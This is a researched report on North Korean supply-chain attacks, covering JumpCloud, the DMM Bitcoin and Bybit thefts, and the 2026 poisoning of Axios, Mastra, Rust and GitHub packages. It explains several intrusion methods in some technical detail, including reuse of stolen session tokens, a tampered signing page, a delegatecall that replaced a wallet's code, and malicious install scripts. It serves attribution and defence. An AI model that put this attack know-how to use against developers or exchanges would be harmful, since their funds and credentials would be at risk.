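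Mandiant had more direct evidence because the hackers did not always hide their location. They normally send traffic through servers they control, called operational relay boxes, and then through a commercial VPN service such as NordVPN or ExpressVPN. A victim's records then show only the VPN's address, which many innocent customers may also use. Sometimes the VPN failed or the hackers forgot to use it, which exposed the relay's address.

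Mandiant observed UNC4899, its name for TraderTraitor, connecting directly to one of these relays from a block of 256 addresses in the Ryugyong-dong district of Pyongyang. It also saw the hackers log in to a Pyongyang address from one of their intermediate machines. That connection was brief, which Mandiant took as a sign that it was a mistake.

These connections are better evidence of the attackers' country than similarities in malware. Hackers can copy another group's code or imitate its domain names. It is much harder to fake a working connection from someone else's address, because the replies go to whoever controls that address. An impostor would have needed to control a machine inside North Korea's small, state-run network and then make the exposure of its address look like a mistake. The Record's *North Korean hackers linked to attempted supply-chain attack on JumpCloud customers*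 notes that North Korea has consistently denied involvement in cryptocurrency thefts, but the denial doesn't explain the connections.

The addresses are weaker evidence of which North Korean unit was responsible, because several teams may well share the block. Kudelski Security found an address from the same block while studying North Koreans who pose as remote IT workers, and determined that an attacker team had kept using it for more than five years.

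The exposed connections show where UNC4899 works from, but linking the group to JumpCloud requires other evidence. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Mandiant made that link from the credentials and reconnaissance data the hackers targeted. Press accounts describe the exposed connections as part of the group's recent activity and don't establish that they happened during the attack on the software company. The attribution to North Korea is still very strong, since CrowdStrike and SentinelOne reached it too. The attribution to TraderTraitor in particular depends more on Mandiant's judgement of how the group behaves.

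In 2023, CrowdStrike called the attackers Labyrinth Chollima. SiliconANGLE (2023) treated that name as equivalent to UNC4736, although Mandiant attributed the JumpCloud attack to UNC4899. CrowdStrike now uses the name only for hackers engaged in espionage, so someone reading the 2023 reports today could mistake the JumpCloud hackers for spies.

### A failed theft or an interrupted search

Reuters reported that the hackers were after JumpCloud's cryptocurrency customers, and Mandiant agreed that this was likely, according to Axios. But Golembiewski said Mandiant had "not identified any successful cryptocurrency theft" where it had visibility. The hackers may have tried to steal cryptocurrency and failed, or JumpCloud may have exposed them while they were still looking for a way to steal it.

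The lesson for a key holder depends on which of these happened. If an attempted theft failed, some control on the customer's side presumably stopped it, even though the hackers had full use of the trusted channel. If JumpCloud interrupted the hackers while they were still searching, the customers' last defences may never have been tested, and the outcome depended on how quickly JumpCloud noticed a few odd database entries.

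The evidence suggests the hackers were interrupted while still searching. Nobody has described an attempted transfer, a blocked transaction or a suspicious request for a signature. The activity Mandiant saw at the software company looks like preparation. The hackers had set up programs to survive a restart, removed their early traces and searched for passwords and information about people. They had about a week before JumpCloud found the commands and began warning customers.

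A week inside a company is short by this group's standards. CoinsPaid, a cryptocurrency payments company, lost $37.3 million on 22 July 2023 in a theft that the FBI attributed to TraderTraitor, according to SecurityWeek. CoinsPaid says it had faced hostile activity since March, including a fake start-up that sent its engineers questions about their technical infrastructure. The hackers later used what they had learned about its systems to create withdrawal requests that looked legitimate. If they needed months to study CoinsPaid, a week inside a JumpCloud customer may not have got them very far.

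The argument for a failed theft has some merit, because Mandiant's evidence comes from a single victim, and the hackers could have gone further at a company that held cryptocurrency. The victim, a software company, may have held none, leaving nothing to steal directly. The hackers may have wanted it as another supplier through which to reach key holders. Mandiant expected North Korean units to keep targeting "high-value individuals within the cryptocurrency industry, and the software solutions they use", according to Duo. Targeting a software supplier would also fit an interrupted search, with one more company between the hackers and the cryptocurrency.

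News coverage and databases don't help much here. The Record called the attack an attempt, but that was before Mandiant confirmed that the hackers had got into a customer's machines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of IT company as part of a supply-chain attack* (2023) classifies the incident as financial theft but mentions no stolen money, so the category probably reflects the presumed motive.

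### The customers nobody has described

JumpCloud has not named the affected organisations. It did not answer when Reuters asked which clients were affected, and Reuters could not establish whether the hackers had stolen any digital currency, according to the Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post. For up to three of the victims, the public doesn't know what business they were in, whether they controlled any wallets, what the hackers did on their machines or what stopped the hackers.

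The CoinsPaid theft came 17 days after JumpCloud found the inserted commands. Fake recruiters had approached CoinsPaid's staff with offers of up to $24,000 a month, then tried during interviews to get them to install either the JumpCloud agent or another program. CoinsPaid doesn't explain why the hackers wanted the agent installed, but it was probably for remote control. An agent takes commands from whichever JumpCloud account it is linked to, and JumpCloud doesn't treat the key that links a device to an account as a secret. A candidate who installed an agent linked to the hackers' own account would have let them run commands on that computer without breaking into JumpCloud.

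This shows that the thieves understood how useful the agent was, but not that CoinsPaid was one of the unnamed customers. CoinsPaid says the successful attack began when an employee answered a fake job offer and opened a malicious test assignment. It doesn't mention receiving a command through JumpCloud or say whether it used the service. The FBI also blamed TraderTraitor for stealing $60 million from the payments firm Alphapo that July, and no public evidence connects that theft to JumpCloud either.

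As with 3CX, any passwords the hackers copied could have led to a later theft. Someone would probably have noticed a large theft on a cryptocurrency's public ledger, but the ledger wouldn't show how the thieves got in.

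## Altering what signers see: Safe{Wallet} and Bybit

In May 2024, TraderTraitor stole 4,502.9 bitcoin, then worth $308 million, from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. The hackers broke into Ginco, which supplied the exchange's wallet software, and apparently altered a legitimate transfer requested by a DMM employee. In February 2025, they used a similar method against Bybit, a much larger exchange, through its wallet supplier, Safe. Bybit's staff signed the instruction that emptied the wallet.

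### The precedent: Ginco and DMM Bitcoin

The Hacker News' *Bitcoin Heist* (2024) reports on a joint statement in which the FBI, the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center and Japan's National Police Agency described the DMM theft. In March 2024, a hacker posing as a recruiter contacted a Ginco employee who had access to the company's wallet management system. The hacker sent the employee a link to a Python script on GitHub, presented as a pre-employment test. The employee copied the code to a personal GitHub page, and the hackers took control of the employee's computer.

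According to the FBI, in mid-May the hackers used the employee's session cookies, the browser form of session tokens, to pose as the employee and enter Ginco's unencrypted communications system. In late May they "likely used this access to manipulate a legitimate transaction request" by a DMM employee. This step moved the money, and the FBI does not present its account of it as certain.

Ginco handled deposits and withdrawals for DMM, according to Trend Micro's *TraderTraitor(トレイダートレイター)とは* (2024). DMM kept its coins in cold wallets, so Trend Micro guesses that the hackers altered a request to move some of them to a hot wallet. The news report *North Korean hackers behind $307 million DMM Bitcoin heist, FBI says* adds that the hackers falsified the amounts and destinations. None of this explains what DMM's approvers saw on their screens. Ginco has described how the hackers deceived its developer,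 but in January 2025 it said that the police investigation limited what it could disclose, according to Trend Micro's *2025年第1四半期の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2025).

Official sources give conflicting dates for the theft. In *Press Conference by SUZUKI Shunichi* (2024), from Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency (FSA), the country's finance minister said that DMM found the loss on 31 May. A weekly summary from the FSA (2024) puts the theft on 13 May, which is probably an error, since it doesn't fit the FBI's sequence of events.

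Alongside the FBI's statement, Japan's Financial Services Agency, police and government cybersecurity centre issued a warning, *北朝鮮を背景とするサイバー攻撃グループ TraderTraitor によるサイバー攻撃について* (2024). It describes hackers who ask a software engineer to teach them programming or to find out why their program doesn't work. The program looks simple and fetches data from the internet, perhaps mostly from a genuine service. But one of the addresses belongs to the hackers, and the program can run any instructions it receives from there. An engineer who reads the code quickly may notice only a clumsy data request.

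The Japanese warning also listed possible signs of an impostor's login: a VPN service, odd hours, or software that the real employee doesn't use. Six weeks later, TraderTraitor got into a Safe developer's computer, and the group's logins to Safe's systems showed two of the three.

### From a developer's Mac to Safe's web page

Safe{Wallet} is a web application for managing multisig wallets. Bybit used it to control a cold wallet holding ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Each transaction needed at least three signatures. Bybit's staff trusted Safe's web page to display proposed transactions and send them to their signing devices.

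On 2 February 2025 the hackers registered an internet address with a name suggesting stock prices. On 4 February a Safe developer downloaded what appeared to be a stock-investment simulator, which connected to that address. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* reports these details from a preliminary investigation by Safe and Mandiant, which Safe had hired. The simulator was a project for Docker, a common tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run, and developers routinely download such projects. Safe said this developer was one of very few employees with the higher level of access needed for their work.

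By 5 February the hackers had used the developer's session tokens to get into Safe's account with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS).

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, usually a short-lived code from a phone or other device. A service of this kind checks the code when the developer logs in, then issues temporary credentials. Each later command carries proof made from those credentials, and the service checks that the proof is valid and the credentials haven't expired. It doesn't require a new code each time, because a developer may send hundreds of commands a day. Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, a laboratory reconstruction of the attack, puts the lifetime of Safe's tokens at 12 hours, long enough for one morning login to cover a working day.

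The hackers copied the credentials after the developer had passed the login check. AWS accepted them from the hackers' machine because they were still valid.

The 12-hour limit did create work for the hackers. A token stolen on the morning of 5 February would have expired that evening, yet they remained active in Safe's systems for more than two weeks, so they must have kept taking fresh tokens from the developer's Mac or found another way to keep access to AWS. Safe said they hijacked active sessions and kept to the developer's schedule. Working the same hours would have made their activity less conspicuous and may also have let them take fresh tokens.

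Also on 5 February, the hackers tried to register their own login device on the developer's account, which would have let them generate login codes. Elastic says the attempt failed because AWS refuses such changes from a temporary token that carries no record of a multi-factor login. The failure is well established, but the reason for it is less certain, because a token issued after a multi-factor login would normally carry that record and Elastic lists how the developer obtained the tokens as unknown.

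The hackers connected from ExpressVPN addresses, and their connections showed that they were using Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, while the developer worked on a Mac. An alert for the unusual addresses or operating system might have exposed them on the first day, as might an alert for the failed registration.

From 5 to 17 February the hackers explored the AWS account. Investigators found traffic on 17 February between the account and a server the hackers controlled, which Elastic interprets as a sign that they had moved from exploring to preparing the attack. By 19 February the hackers had altered the JavaScript code that browsers run when they load Safe's web page.

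The browser's security check passed for much the same reason that 3CX's signature check had. A browser checks that a page comes from the server it asked for and that nobody changed it along the way. The hackers had changed the file in Safe's own AWS storage, so the real server delivered the altered page over a properly encrypted connection. They also didn't have to wait for customers to install an update, because a browser can fetch the current code when someone opens the page.

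The altered script activated only when the wallet about to sign was Bybit's cold wallet or one address that the hackers controlled, presumably for testing. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, said that anyone using Safe's multisig service could in theory have been a victim, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*.

The attackers waited at most two days for Bybit to make a transfer. On 21 February they emptied the wallet, then removed their code from Safe's page.

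### One instruction that replaced the wallet's code

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, by Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) of the security firm NCC Group, reconstructs the fraudulent transaction from the altered script and the public ledger. Bybit's staff thought they were approving a routine transfer of ether from the exchange's cold wallet to another of its wallets.

On Ethereum, a wallet can be a smart contract, which is a program on the public ledger with its own address, balance and storage. Bybit's wallet used two smart contracts. One, called a proxy, held the funds at the wallet's address. The other contained the code that checked signatures and carried out transfers. The proxy kept the second contract's address in its first storage slot. Whenever the wallet received a request, the proxy ran whatever code was at the address in that slot.

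Bybit's signers each signed the same message describing what the wallet should do, and Safe's server collected the signatures. Once the message had three signatures, anyone could submit it to Ethereum in a single transaction.

Just before each signer's device received the message, the hackers' script saved a copy of the routine transfer, replaced the contents and sent the new version to the device. Rivas and colleagues infer that the web page kept displaying the routine transfer.

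| Part of the message | Routine transfer on the page | Message sent to the signing device |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A smart contract that the hackers had published |
| Amount of ether | The amount Bybit meant to move | Zero |
| Attached data | None | A request to run a function named "transfer", with the address of a second contract belonging to the hackers |
| Type of operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a delegatecall |

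The last row made the theft possible. A smart contract can call another contract's code in two ways. Suppose contract B has a function that writes the number 7 in the first storage slot, and contract A calls it. An ordinary call puts the 7 in B's first slot and leaves A unchanged. A delegatecall runs B's code as if it were A's own, so the 7 goes in A's first slot, and the code can also spend A's money.

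Delegatecall has legitimate uses. Bybit's proxy used it whenever it ran the wallet's logic, which was stored in a separate contract. Delegatecall is dangerous when nobody has checked the code it runs.

The theft then took five steps:

1. The hackers submitted the message and its three signatures to Bybit's wallet.
2. The wallet's working code checked the signatures. Three authorised people had signed exactly this message, so the check passed.
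3. Because the message specified a delegatecall, the wallet ran the hackers' first contract as its own code.
4. That contract had a function named "transfer", like the standard function for sending tokens, but it sent nothing. It wrote the address it had received into the first storage slot.
5. The first slot of Bybit's wallet now held the address of the hackers' second contract, so the proxy ran that contract's code from then on.

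The rule requiring three signatures was part of the code that the wallet no longer used, so the hackers could now withdraw everything without anyone at Bybit signing again. They took 401,347 ether, along with other tokens.

Replacing the wallet's code let the attackers take everything in it, whereas changing the destination of the routine transfer would have got them only the amount Bybit was moving that day. The message they needed signed moved no money, so a signer who looked only for a suspicious amount would have seen a zero.

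After each signature, the script restored the details of the routine transfer and sent them to Safe's server with the signature, which didn't match them because it was for the altered message. The server evidently accepted the mismatch, because the other signers received the routine transfer for approval. Safe later added a check that rejects a signature if it doesn't belong to the proposed transaction. This check would have blocked this version of the attack, but Rivas and colleagues point out that the hackers controlled the page and could still have changed what it displayed. The hackers could presumably have stored the altered message on the server and shown the signers something else.

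In early March, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said the thieves had already converted 417,348 ether into bitcoin and spread it across 6,954 wallets, according to The Hacker News. That was more ether than they had stolen directly, presumably because they had first exchanged the other stolen tokens for ether. Zhou said more than 77% of the funds remained traceable, but only 3% had been frozen.

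### Three signers, one page

Extra signatures help only when the signers have separate ways of checking a transaction, but Bybit's three signers all read the transaction on the same altered page.

Let *p* be the chance that hackers gain control of the page, and *q* the chance that a signer notices the altered message on their own device and refuses to sign. If signers notice independently of one another, the chance that hackers obtain three signatures is *p* × (1 − *q*)³. With one signer, it is *p* × (1 − *q*).

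If the signers can't interpret what their devices display, *q* is zero and both formulas give *p*, so extra signers add no protection. If each signer has an even chance of noticing, one signer stops half of the attacks that reach this stage and three stop seven-eighths.

In practice *q* was probably low for Bybit's signers. Rivas and colleagues compared how the original and altered messages would look in MetaMask, a popular wallet program, and on a Trezor hardware wallet. Both can display the parts of a structured message separately, so a signer could have seen a different destination, a long string of data and a 1 where there would normally be a 0. But neither translated the data into words such as "replace this wallet's code". The standard for structured messages covers the outer message and doesn't specify how to decode an instruction nested inside it.

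Some hardware wallets don't support that standard, so their owners would have been signing blind. Rivas and colleagues don't establish which devices Bybit used, so the screen images they present are examples rather than evidence of what the signers saw.

Even a signer who noticed the 1 might have had a reason to accept it. Bybit's usual transfers of ether to its hot wallet were ordinary calls, but on 14 January Bybit had deliberately used a delegatecall to move some tokens. A signer who remembered that transfer could have thought the new one was similar.

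That precedent also shows why the formula overestimates the protection a group of signers provides. It assumes that signers make mistakes independently, but colleagues share the same training, expect the same transfer and remember the same earlier transactions. If one of them finds a 1 unremarkable, the others probably will too. The second and third signers may also have been reassured by seeing that a colleague had already approved the transaction.

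Bybit's keys were in cold storage, and the hackers did not need to copy them. The FSA concluded in *暗号資産交換業等におけるサイバーセキュリティ強化に向けた取組方針* (2026) that an exchange can no longer assume its funds are safe just because it uses a cold wallet, since attackers now often work through deception and outside contractors. Deloitte Tohmatsu's study for the regulator, *暗号資産関連業者におけるサイバーセキュリティの課題と対策に関する研究調査* (2026), describes attacks that alter a web interface, or the software that drafts unsigned transactions, and then rely on the genuine signing process. The study cites the analysis firm TRM Labs, which found that the Bybit theft accounted for 51% of the $2.87 billion in cryptocurrency that hackers stole in 2025.

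### The argument over blame

In the hours after the theft, Safe said it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its official web page. If the page had not been compromised, Bybit's own computers would have been the obvious place to look.

On 26 February, Bybit published an interim report from the security firm Sygnia. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reported Sygnia's finding that hackers had apparently compromised a Safe developer's machine and injected a script aimed at Bybit's wallet. Bybit said that its own infrastructure had not been compromised. According to CryptoSlate, Safe acknowledged in a separate statement that day that the hackers had used a compromised machine to submit a disguised transaction.

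Sygnia and Mandiant both placed the break-in at Safe. Sygnia's findings deserve some scrutiny because Bybit released them and they suited Bybit, but Mandiant was working for Safe, which had reason to prefer a different answer. The altered script also explains the theft without any intrusion at Bybit. The hackers didn't need inside information to identify the signers, because Safe treats the signatures it collects as public and shares them through its servers.

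The altered page could mislead signers about a transaction, but the wallet still needed three valid signatures from Bybit. Elastic's summary of the investigations, which calls Safe the "sole point of failure", is therefore fair about where the hackers broke in but misleading about why the theft succeeded.

Rivas and colleagues put more of the responsibility on Bybit. They say its staff signed blindly and trusted whatever Safe's page displayed, but their evidence doesn't fully support this because they don't know what appeared on the signers' devices. Their criticism of the wallet's design is stronger. Bybit mainly needed to send ether and tokens, but it used a general-purpose wallet that could run any contract's code by delegatecall. A simpler wallet without that function would not have been vulnerable to this attack, and its messages would have been easier to read. They also suggest that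 an internal service could have compared each transaction with Bybit's policies, which is one of several possible independent checks.

Safe responded to the general criticism by saying that verifying a transaction's outcome is "not just a user and education problem" but one for the whole industry, The Hacker News reported. Safe has a point, because even careful signers with good hardware would have faced a long string of data that their devices couldn't translate. Telling them to read it more closely would not have helped much, although they could have refused to sign anything they didn't understand.

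But the state of the industry doesn't excuse either company. Safe let one developer's session reach the files behind a page that customers used to authorise very large transfers, and it missed signs of the intruders for two weeks. Bybit knew it was signing with a general-purpose wallet through an outside company's web page. It chose to protect well over $1 billion this way, and it could have required another check before anyone signed.

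Japan's authorities took a similar view of DMM Bitcoin. In September 2024, after an on-site inspection, they ordered the exchange to improve its operations because of serious problems in how it managed its systems and the risk of losing customers' coins, according to the FSA. The order came three months before the public learned of Ginco's part in the theft. The FBI later explained how the hackers got in, but its account gave no reason to think DMM's own controls had been adequate. DMM announced in December that it was closing.

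### What the evidence establishes

The best evidence of tampering is public. The Wayback Machine, a public web archive, saved a copy of Safe's page with the malicious code on 19 February and a copy without it after the theft. The fraudulent transaction is on Ethereum's public ledger, so independent researchers could compare the script's replacement values with the message Bybit's staff signed.

Much less evidence survives from the developer's Mac because the hackers deleted their malware and the machine's command history. Heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* notes that Safe called its report preliminary and warned that these deletions had left gaps.

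Later accounts fill some of the gaps with details from other attacks. Elastic recreated the intrusion, from the developer's Mac to the altered page, using malware that researchers had recovered elsewhere, and published a list of its assumptions.

| Stage | What investigators found | What remains unknown or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the developer | The developer downloaded a false stock simulator, which contacted the hackers' address | Who approached the developer, through which service and with what story |
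| Taking over the Mac | The hackers had malware on it and later deleted it | Whether it was the same malware that Elastic tested |
| Entering AWS | They used the developer's session tokens through a VPN | How the developer obtained and stored the tokens, and exactly what they permitted |
| Exploring AWS | They were active from 5 February, with control traffic on 17 February | Which tools they used, what they examined and whether they had another foothold |
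| Changing the page | Archived copies contain the malicious code | Whether they overwrote one file or rebuilt and republished the whole application |
| Obtaining signatures | Three authorised signatures approved the altered message | What appeared on each signer's page and device |

Elastic acknowledges these limits but is less careful in its main findings, where it names a weakness in PyYAML, a library for reading data files, as the way the hackers got in. It lists among its assumptions that the malware at Safe may not match the samples it used. There is some basis for assuming a match, because the simulator resembled one that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, had found in the group's other attacks. The PyYAML explanation is a reasonable theory about the Safe intrusion, but a company shouldn't treat it as a confirmed cause.

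Elastic's account of the final step also differs from that of Rivas and colleagues. Elastic writes that the hackers initiated a fraudulent transaction, which triggered the script. Rivas and colleagues write that the script waited for Bybit to begin a real transfer and then replaced the contents, and the script itself fits this version better. Elastic's reconstruction stopped at the altered web page and didn't cover the Ethereum transaction, so Rivas and colleagues are the better guide on this step.

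In the laboratory, Elastic ran a version of the simulator inside a Docker container with broad access to the Mac. Apple's security framework couldn't monitor individual programs inside the container. It could detect Docker reading files that held AWS credentials, but Docker often does that during normal development, so a security product might well ignore it. This could explain why nothing stopped the malware on the Safe developer's machine, although nobody has shown that the malware ran in a container there.

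Two other investigations support the FBI's attribution to North Korea, which the FBI did not explain. Mandiant examined the intrusion for Safe and named TraderTraitor. The pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT separately linked the theft to Lazarus by following the stolen funds, according to Rivas and colleagues. Mandiant's conclusion draws on traces inside Safe's systems and ZachXBT's on public ledgers, so they are less likely to share a mistake than two reports based on the same malware.

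## Poisoned open-source packages in 2026

The hackers who altered Safe's web page targeted one customer's wallet. In 2026, North Korean hackers also used open-source packages to spread malware, which ran on the machine of anyone who installed them. A package is ready-made code that programmers add to their own programs. They download packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and crates.io for Rust.

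### How a new release spreads

A program comes with a list of the packages it needs. When a developer runs the install command, npm downloads the listed packages, then the packages those packages need, and so on. A company can therefore rely on a package without knowing it. Tens of thousands of packages depend on Axios, according to Vanderlee and Carrera.

The list usually gives a range of versions for each package. For example, the entry "^1.14.0" accepts any version from 1.14.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, and npm normally picks the newest. If version 1.14.1 comes out at 00:21, a machine that installs the program at 00:22 can get it. Many projects also keep a lockfile, which records the exact versions they used last time. A machine that installs strictly from the lockfile ignores new releases until someone updates the lockfile.

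Packages are often installed with nobody watching, because many companies have build systems that download them again whenever a programmer changes the code. A package can include a script that runs during installation, with the same access to files and passwords as the person or system installing it. npm ran these scripts by default until version 12, in July 2026, so malicious code could run even if the program never used the package.

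npm accepts a new release if it comes from an account with the right to publish that package. It did not require the 2026 releases to match the projects' public source code. The person who holds the account may be a volunteer working from a single laptop. An intruder who takes over that account can reach everyone who installs the package, without having to break into a build server as the 3CX hackers did.

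Sometimes an AI agent chooses the package. Vanderlee and Carrera cite a report that North Korean hackers uploaded malicious cryptocurrency-themed packages, and that an AI coding agent later helped add one to a genuine trading project.

### Three hours of Axios

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send and receive data over the web. Developers and build systems download it more than 100 million times a week. In March 2026, hackers deceived its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, with an approach he said they had tailored "specifically to me" (The Hacker News, 2026).

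Saayman described the deception in a post-mortem, which Solar Designer copied to a security mailing list (*Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, 2026). About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted him and invited him to a Slack workspace. The workspace had the company's branding, channels where people shared LinkedIn posts, and what he presumed were fake profiles of the company's team and of other open-source maintainers.

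The hackers then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting, which seemed to have several people in it. A message during the meeting said that something on Saayman's computer was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item, which gave the hackers remote control of his machine, and they took his npm credentials. Saayman later recognised the method in Inman and Hernandez's account of UNC1069's fake Zoom call.

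| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The hackers published plain-crypto-js, a package named to resemble the popular crypto-js |
| 31 March, 00:21 | They published Axios 1.14.1, which required a new, malicious version of plain-crypto-js |
| Around 01:00 | They did the same to an older line of Axios, with version 0.30.4. Outsiders detected the attack and reported it on the project's GitHub page, and the hackers deleted the reports |
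| 01:38 | Another Axios developer proposed a warning on the two versions, told users about the deleted reports and contacted npm |
| 03:15 | npm removed both versions of Axios |
| 03:29 | npm removed plain-crypto-js |

The hackers added one new dependency, plain-crypto-js, to each release and left Axios's own code unchanged. During installation, a script in plain-crypto-js identified the computer's operating system and downloaded a matching backdoor. According to Larsen and colleagues, the script then tried to delete itself and replace the file that had launched it with a harmless version, so someone who inspected the package afterwards might have found nothing wrong. The backdoor contacted the hackers' server every 60 seconds for instructions and could list files and run further programs.

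Trend Micro reported that legitimate releases of the main Axios line came through an automated process on GitHub. The hackers bypassed it by publishing from the command line with Saayman's account. The project had left this second way of publishing open, so VentureBeat was too generous in writing that Axios "had adopted every defense the security community recommended".

Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, reported that a second axios maintainer lacked the rights to revoke the hijacked account's access or to stop it from undoing his fixes.

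VentureBeat reported that the security firm Huntress detected the first infections 89 seconds after the malicious release and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers. Google helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. These figures cover only the two firms' own customers, so the total was higher. OpenAI was also exposed.

At the usual rate of 100 million a week, there would have been about 1.7 million downloads of the package in the 174 minutes that version 1.14.1 was available. This is a loose upper limit on the number of infected machines. The actual number was probably far smaller, because build systems download the same package repeatedly and many requests would have been for older versions named in lockfiles.

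The attribution to UNC1069 is strong. Google based it on the backdoor and on servers the group had used before, and Microsoft (2026) blames the same group, which it calls Sapphire Sleet. The fake meeting is also consistent with the attribution. Google has since renamed the group MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE.

### Mastra and the question of AI keys

Mastra is an open-source framework for building AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. On 17 June 2026, hackers published malicious versions of its packages through the npm account of a former contributor. Choda (2026) reports that the account could still publish packages across the whole project long after its owner had stopped contributing. Mastra's co-founder said the hackers had used a token associated with the contributor's account.

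The day before, the hackers had published easy-day-js, an imitation of the popular date library dayjs. The first version, 1.11.21, contained only genuine dayjs code. About 18 hours later they published version 1.11.22, which added a malicious installation script. The altered Mastra packages required version 1.11.21 or later, so npm installed 1.11.22. Anyone who looked up the version named in Mastra's dependency list would have found harmless code.

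Chainguard's *@mastra npm scope takeover* counts 143 packages, all published within 45 minutes. Together they had more than 30 million downloads a month, less than a tenth of Axios's total. Microsoft noticed that an automated process had published every earlier version of the main Mastra package, but someone published the new version by hand from an anonymous email address. The project's public source code had no matching change.

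The malware looked for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions in the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers. It also copied browsing history and listed the computer's applications and running processes. The automatic collection that Microsoft describes recorded which wallets were installed, so it was closer to an inventory than a theft, although Chainguard calls the malware a wallet stealer. Like the browser histories from the 3CX attack, this information would have helped the hackers decide which machines were worth more effort. They installed a second backdoor on high-value targets, then gave themselves the highest privileges on those machines.

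Microsoft's list doesn't include API keys for AI services, which let a program use a company's language model and charge the key owner's account. Vega's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) points out that developers routinely install Mastra on machines that hold such keys, along with credentials for cloud services and build systems. The hackers could run any program on an infected machine, so they could have accessed the keys stored there. That justifies replacing the keys, as Microsoft advises for any credentials on affected systems, but it doesn't show that the hackers looked for them or took any.

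Microsoft attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence. It had seen the group use the second backdoor and its servers in earlier campaigns. That backdoor also shares some unusual details with the Windows version of the Axios backdoor. Both identified themselves to the hackers' server as a long-obsolete version of Internet Explorer, and both started through an entry named "MicrosoftUpdate". An imitator could have copied those details from Google's report on Axios, which was already public, so the reused servers are stronger evidence of the group's involvement.

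### Rust packages and three earlier JavaScript cases

On 20 August 2026, hackers used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of three Rust packages. The best known was arrayref, a small utility with more than 245 million downloads. SecurityWeek's *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers* reports that it is present in about 75% of environments that use Rust.

*Supply chain attack on arrayref* (Goregaokar, 2026) describes how the Rust project's security team responded. The hackers made arrayref depend on a new package whose script downloaded malware while the program was compiling. They also withdrew arrayref's recent genuine versions, presumably to steer people towards the malicious one. An outside security firm warned the team about the new package at 07:15 UTC, the same minute the altered arrayref appeared. The hackers published the other two packages about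 20 minutes later. The team removed all three after 86 to 107 minutes online.

Goregaokar writes that the maintainer's computer or credentials were likely compromised, but doesn't name a culprit. The security firm Wiz linked the attack to state-backed North Korean hackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack*. This attribution is weaker than those for Axios and Mastra because it rests on one company's assessment.

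AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* attributes the Axios compromise and three earlier compromises of JavaScript packages to the group that Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet, with medium confidence. The first was typo-crypto, in March 2025. Few people downloaded it, and its malicious code ran only when it received a particular input, so Amazon thinks the hackers were testing their methods. The other two were debug and chalk, in September 2025, which the hackers compromised by deceiving a maintainer, as with Axios. Wiz found that the September attack affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

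Amazon bases its attribution on reused code, similar techniques and traces of the servers that controlled the malware. The techniques are the weakest evidence, because ordinary criminals also deceive maintainers and hide malware in installation scripts. Medium confidence seems right for the three earlier attacks. The attribution of the Axios attack doesn't depend on Amazon's comparison.

### PolinRider's rewritten repositories

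The PolinRider campaign spreads mainly through GitHub repositories, the online folders where programmers keep a project's source code and its history. The hackers first infect a developer's computer, often with a fake job offer and a coding test. They then use the developer's GitHub access to add malware to projects the developer already owns.

The malware rewrites the developer's earlier changes but keeps the original author, message and date, so someone who checks the project's recent history sees familiar entries. Depending on the version, the malicious code runs when someone builds or tests the project, or just opens its folder in the code editor VS Code.

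OpenSourceMalware, a research site that tracks the campaign, first found 675 compromised repositories and raised its count to 1,951 a few weeks later. ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the security firm Apiiro had counted at least 7,609, belonging to 2,330 accounts. The hackers altered 2,040 of them between 27 October and 6 November.

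These are counts of repositories, not infected machines, so they don't show that PolinRider is bigger than Axios. Most of the repositories probably have few users. In one round of the count, OpenSourceMalware found 2,260 in personal accounts and only 157 in organisations' accounts. The campaign has also reached packages. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Target Open Source Developers in Supply Chain Attacks* reported that the security firm Socket had found more than 100 compromised packages and repositories.

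PolinRider targets credentials more directly than the Axios and Mastra malware did. Earlier waves installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and secrets stored for use by other software. *North Korean Hackers Target Open-Source Devs With Hidden Malware* (Blake, 2026) reports that Socket warned victims could lose credentials for package registries, source code, cloud services and build systems. A stolen registry credential would let the hackers poison another package, whose users could then lose their credentials too.

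The Hacker News reported in November 2026 that researchers generally consider PolinRider an offshoot of Contagious Interview, a long-running North Korean operation that uses fake job interviews. OpenSourceMalware attributes PolinRider to the Lazarus Group, a name too broad to identify a specific unit. Trend Micro described a very similar campaign that also used altered histories and VS Code, and attributed it to a group known as Void Dokkaebi or Famous Chollima. Several firms support the link to North Korea, but much of their support depends on the same overlap with Contagious Interview. Nothing ties PolinRider to UNC1069 in particular.

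### Infecting first and choosing later

The attacks through X_TRADER, 3CX, JumpCloud and Safe took longer and mostly reached fewer machines.

| Attack | How long the malware was available | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| X_TRADER | Almost nine months | Anyone who downloaded a retired trading program |
| 3CX | About a week before discovery | Anyone who installed the phone app or its update |
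| JumpCloud | About a week before discovery | Fewer than ten chosen devices |
| Safe{Wallet} | About two days | Visitors to the page, but the code activated only for Bybit's wallet and one belonging to the hackers |
| Axios | Just under three hours | Anyone whose installation accepted the newest version |
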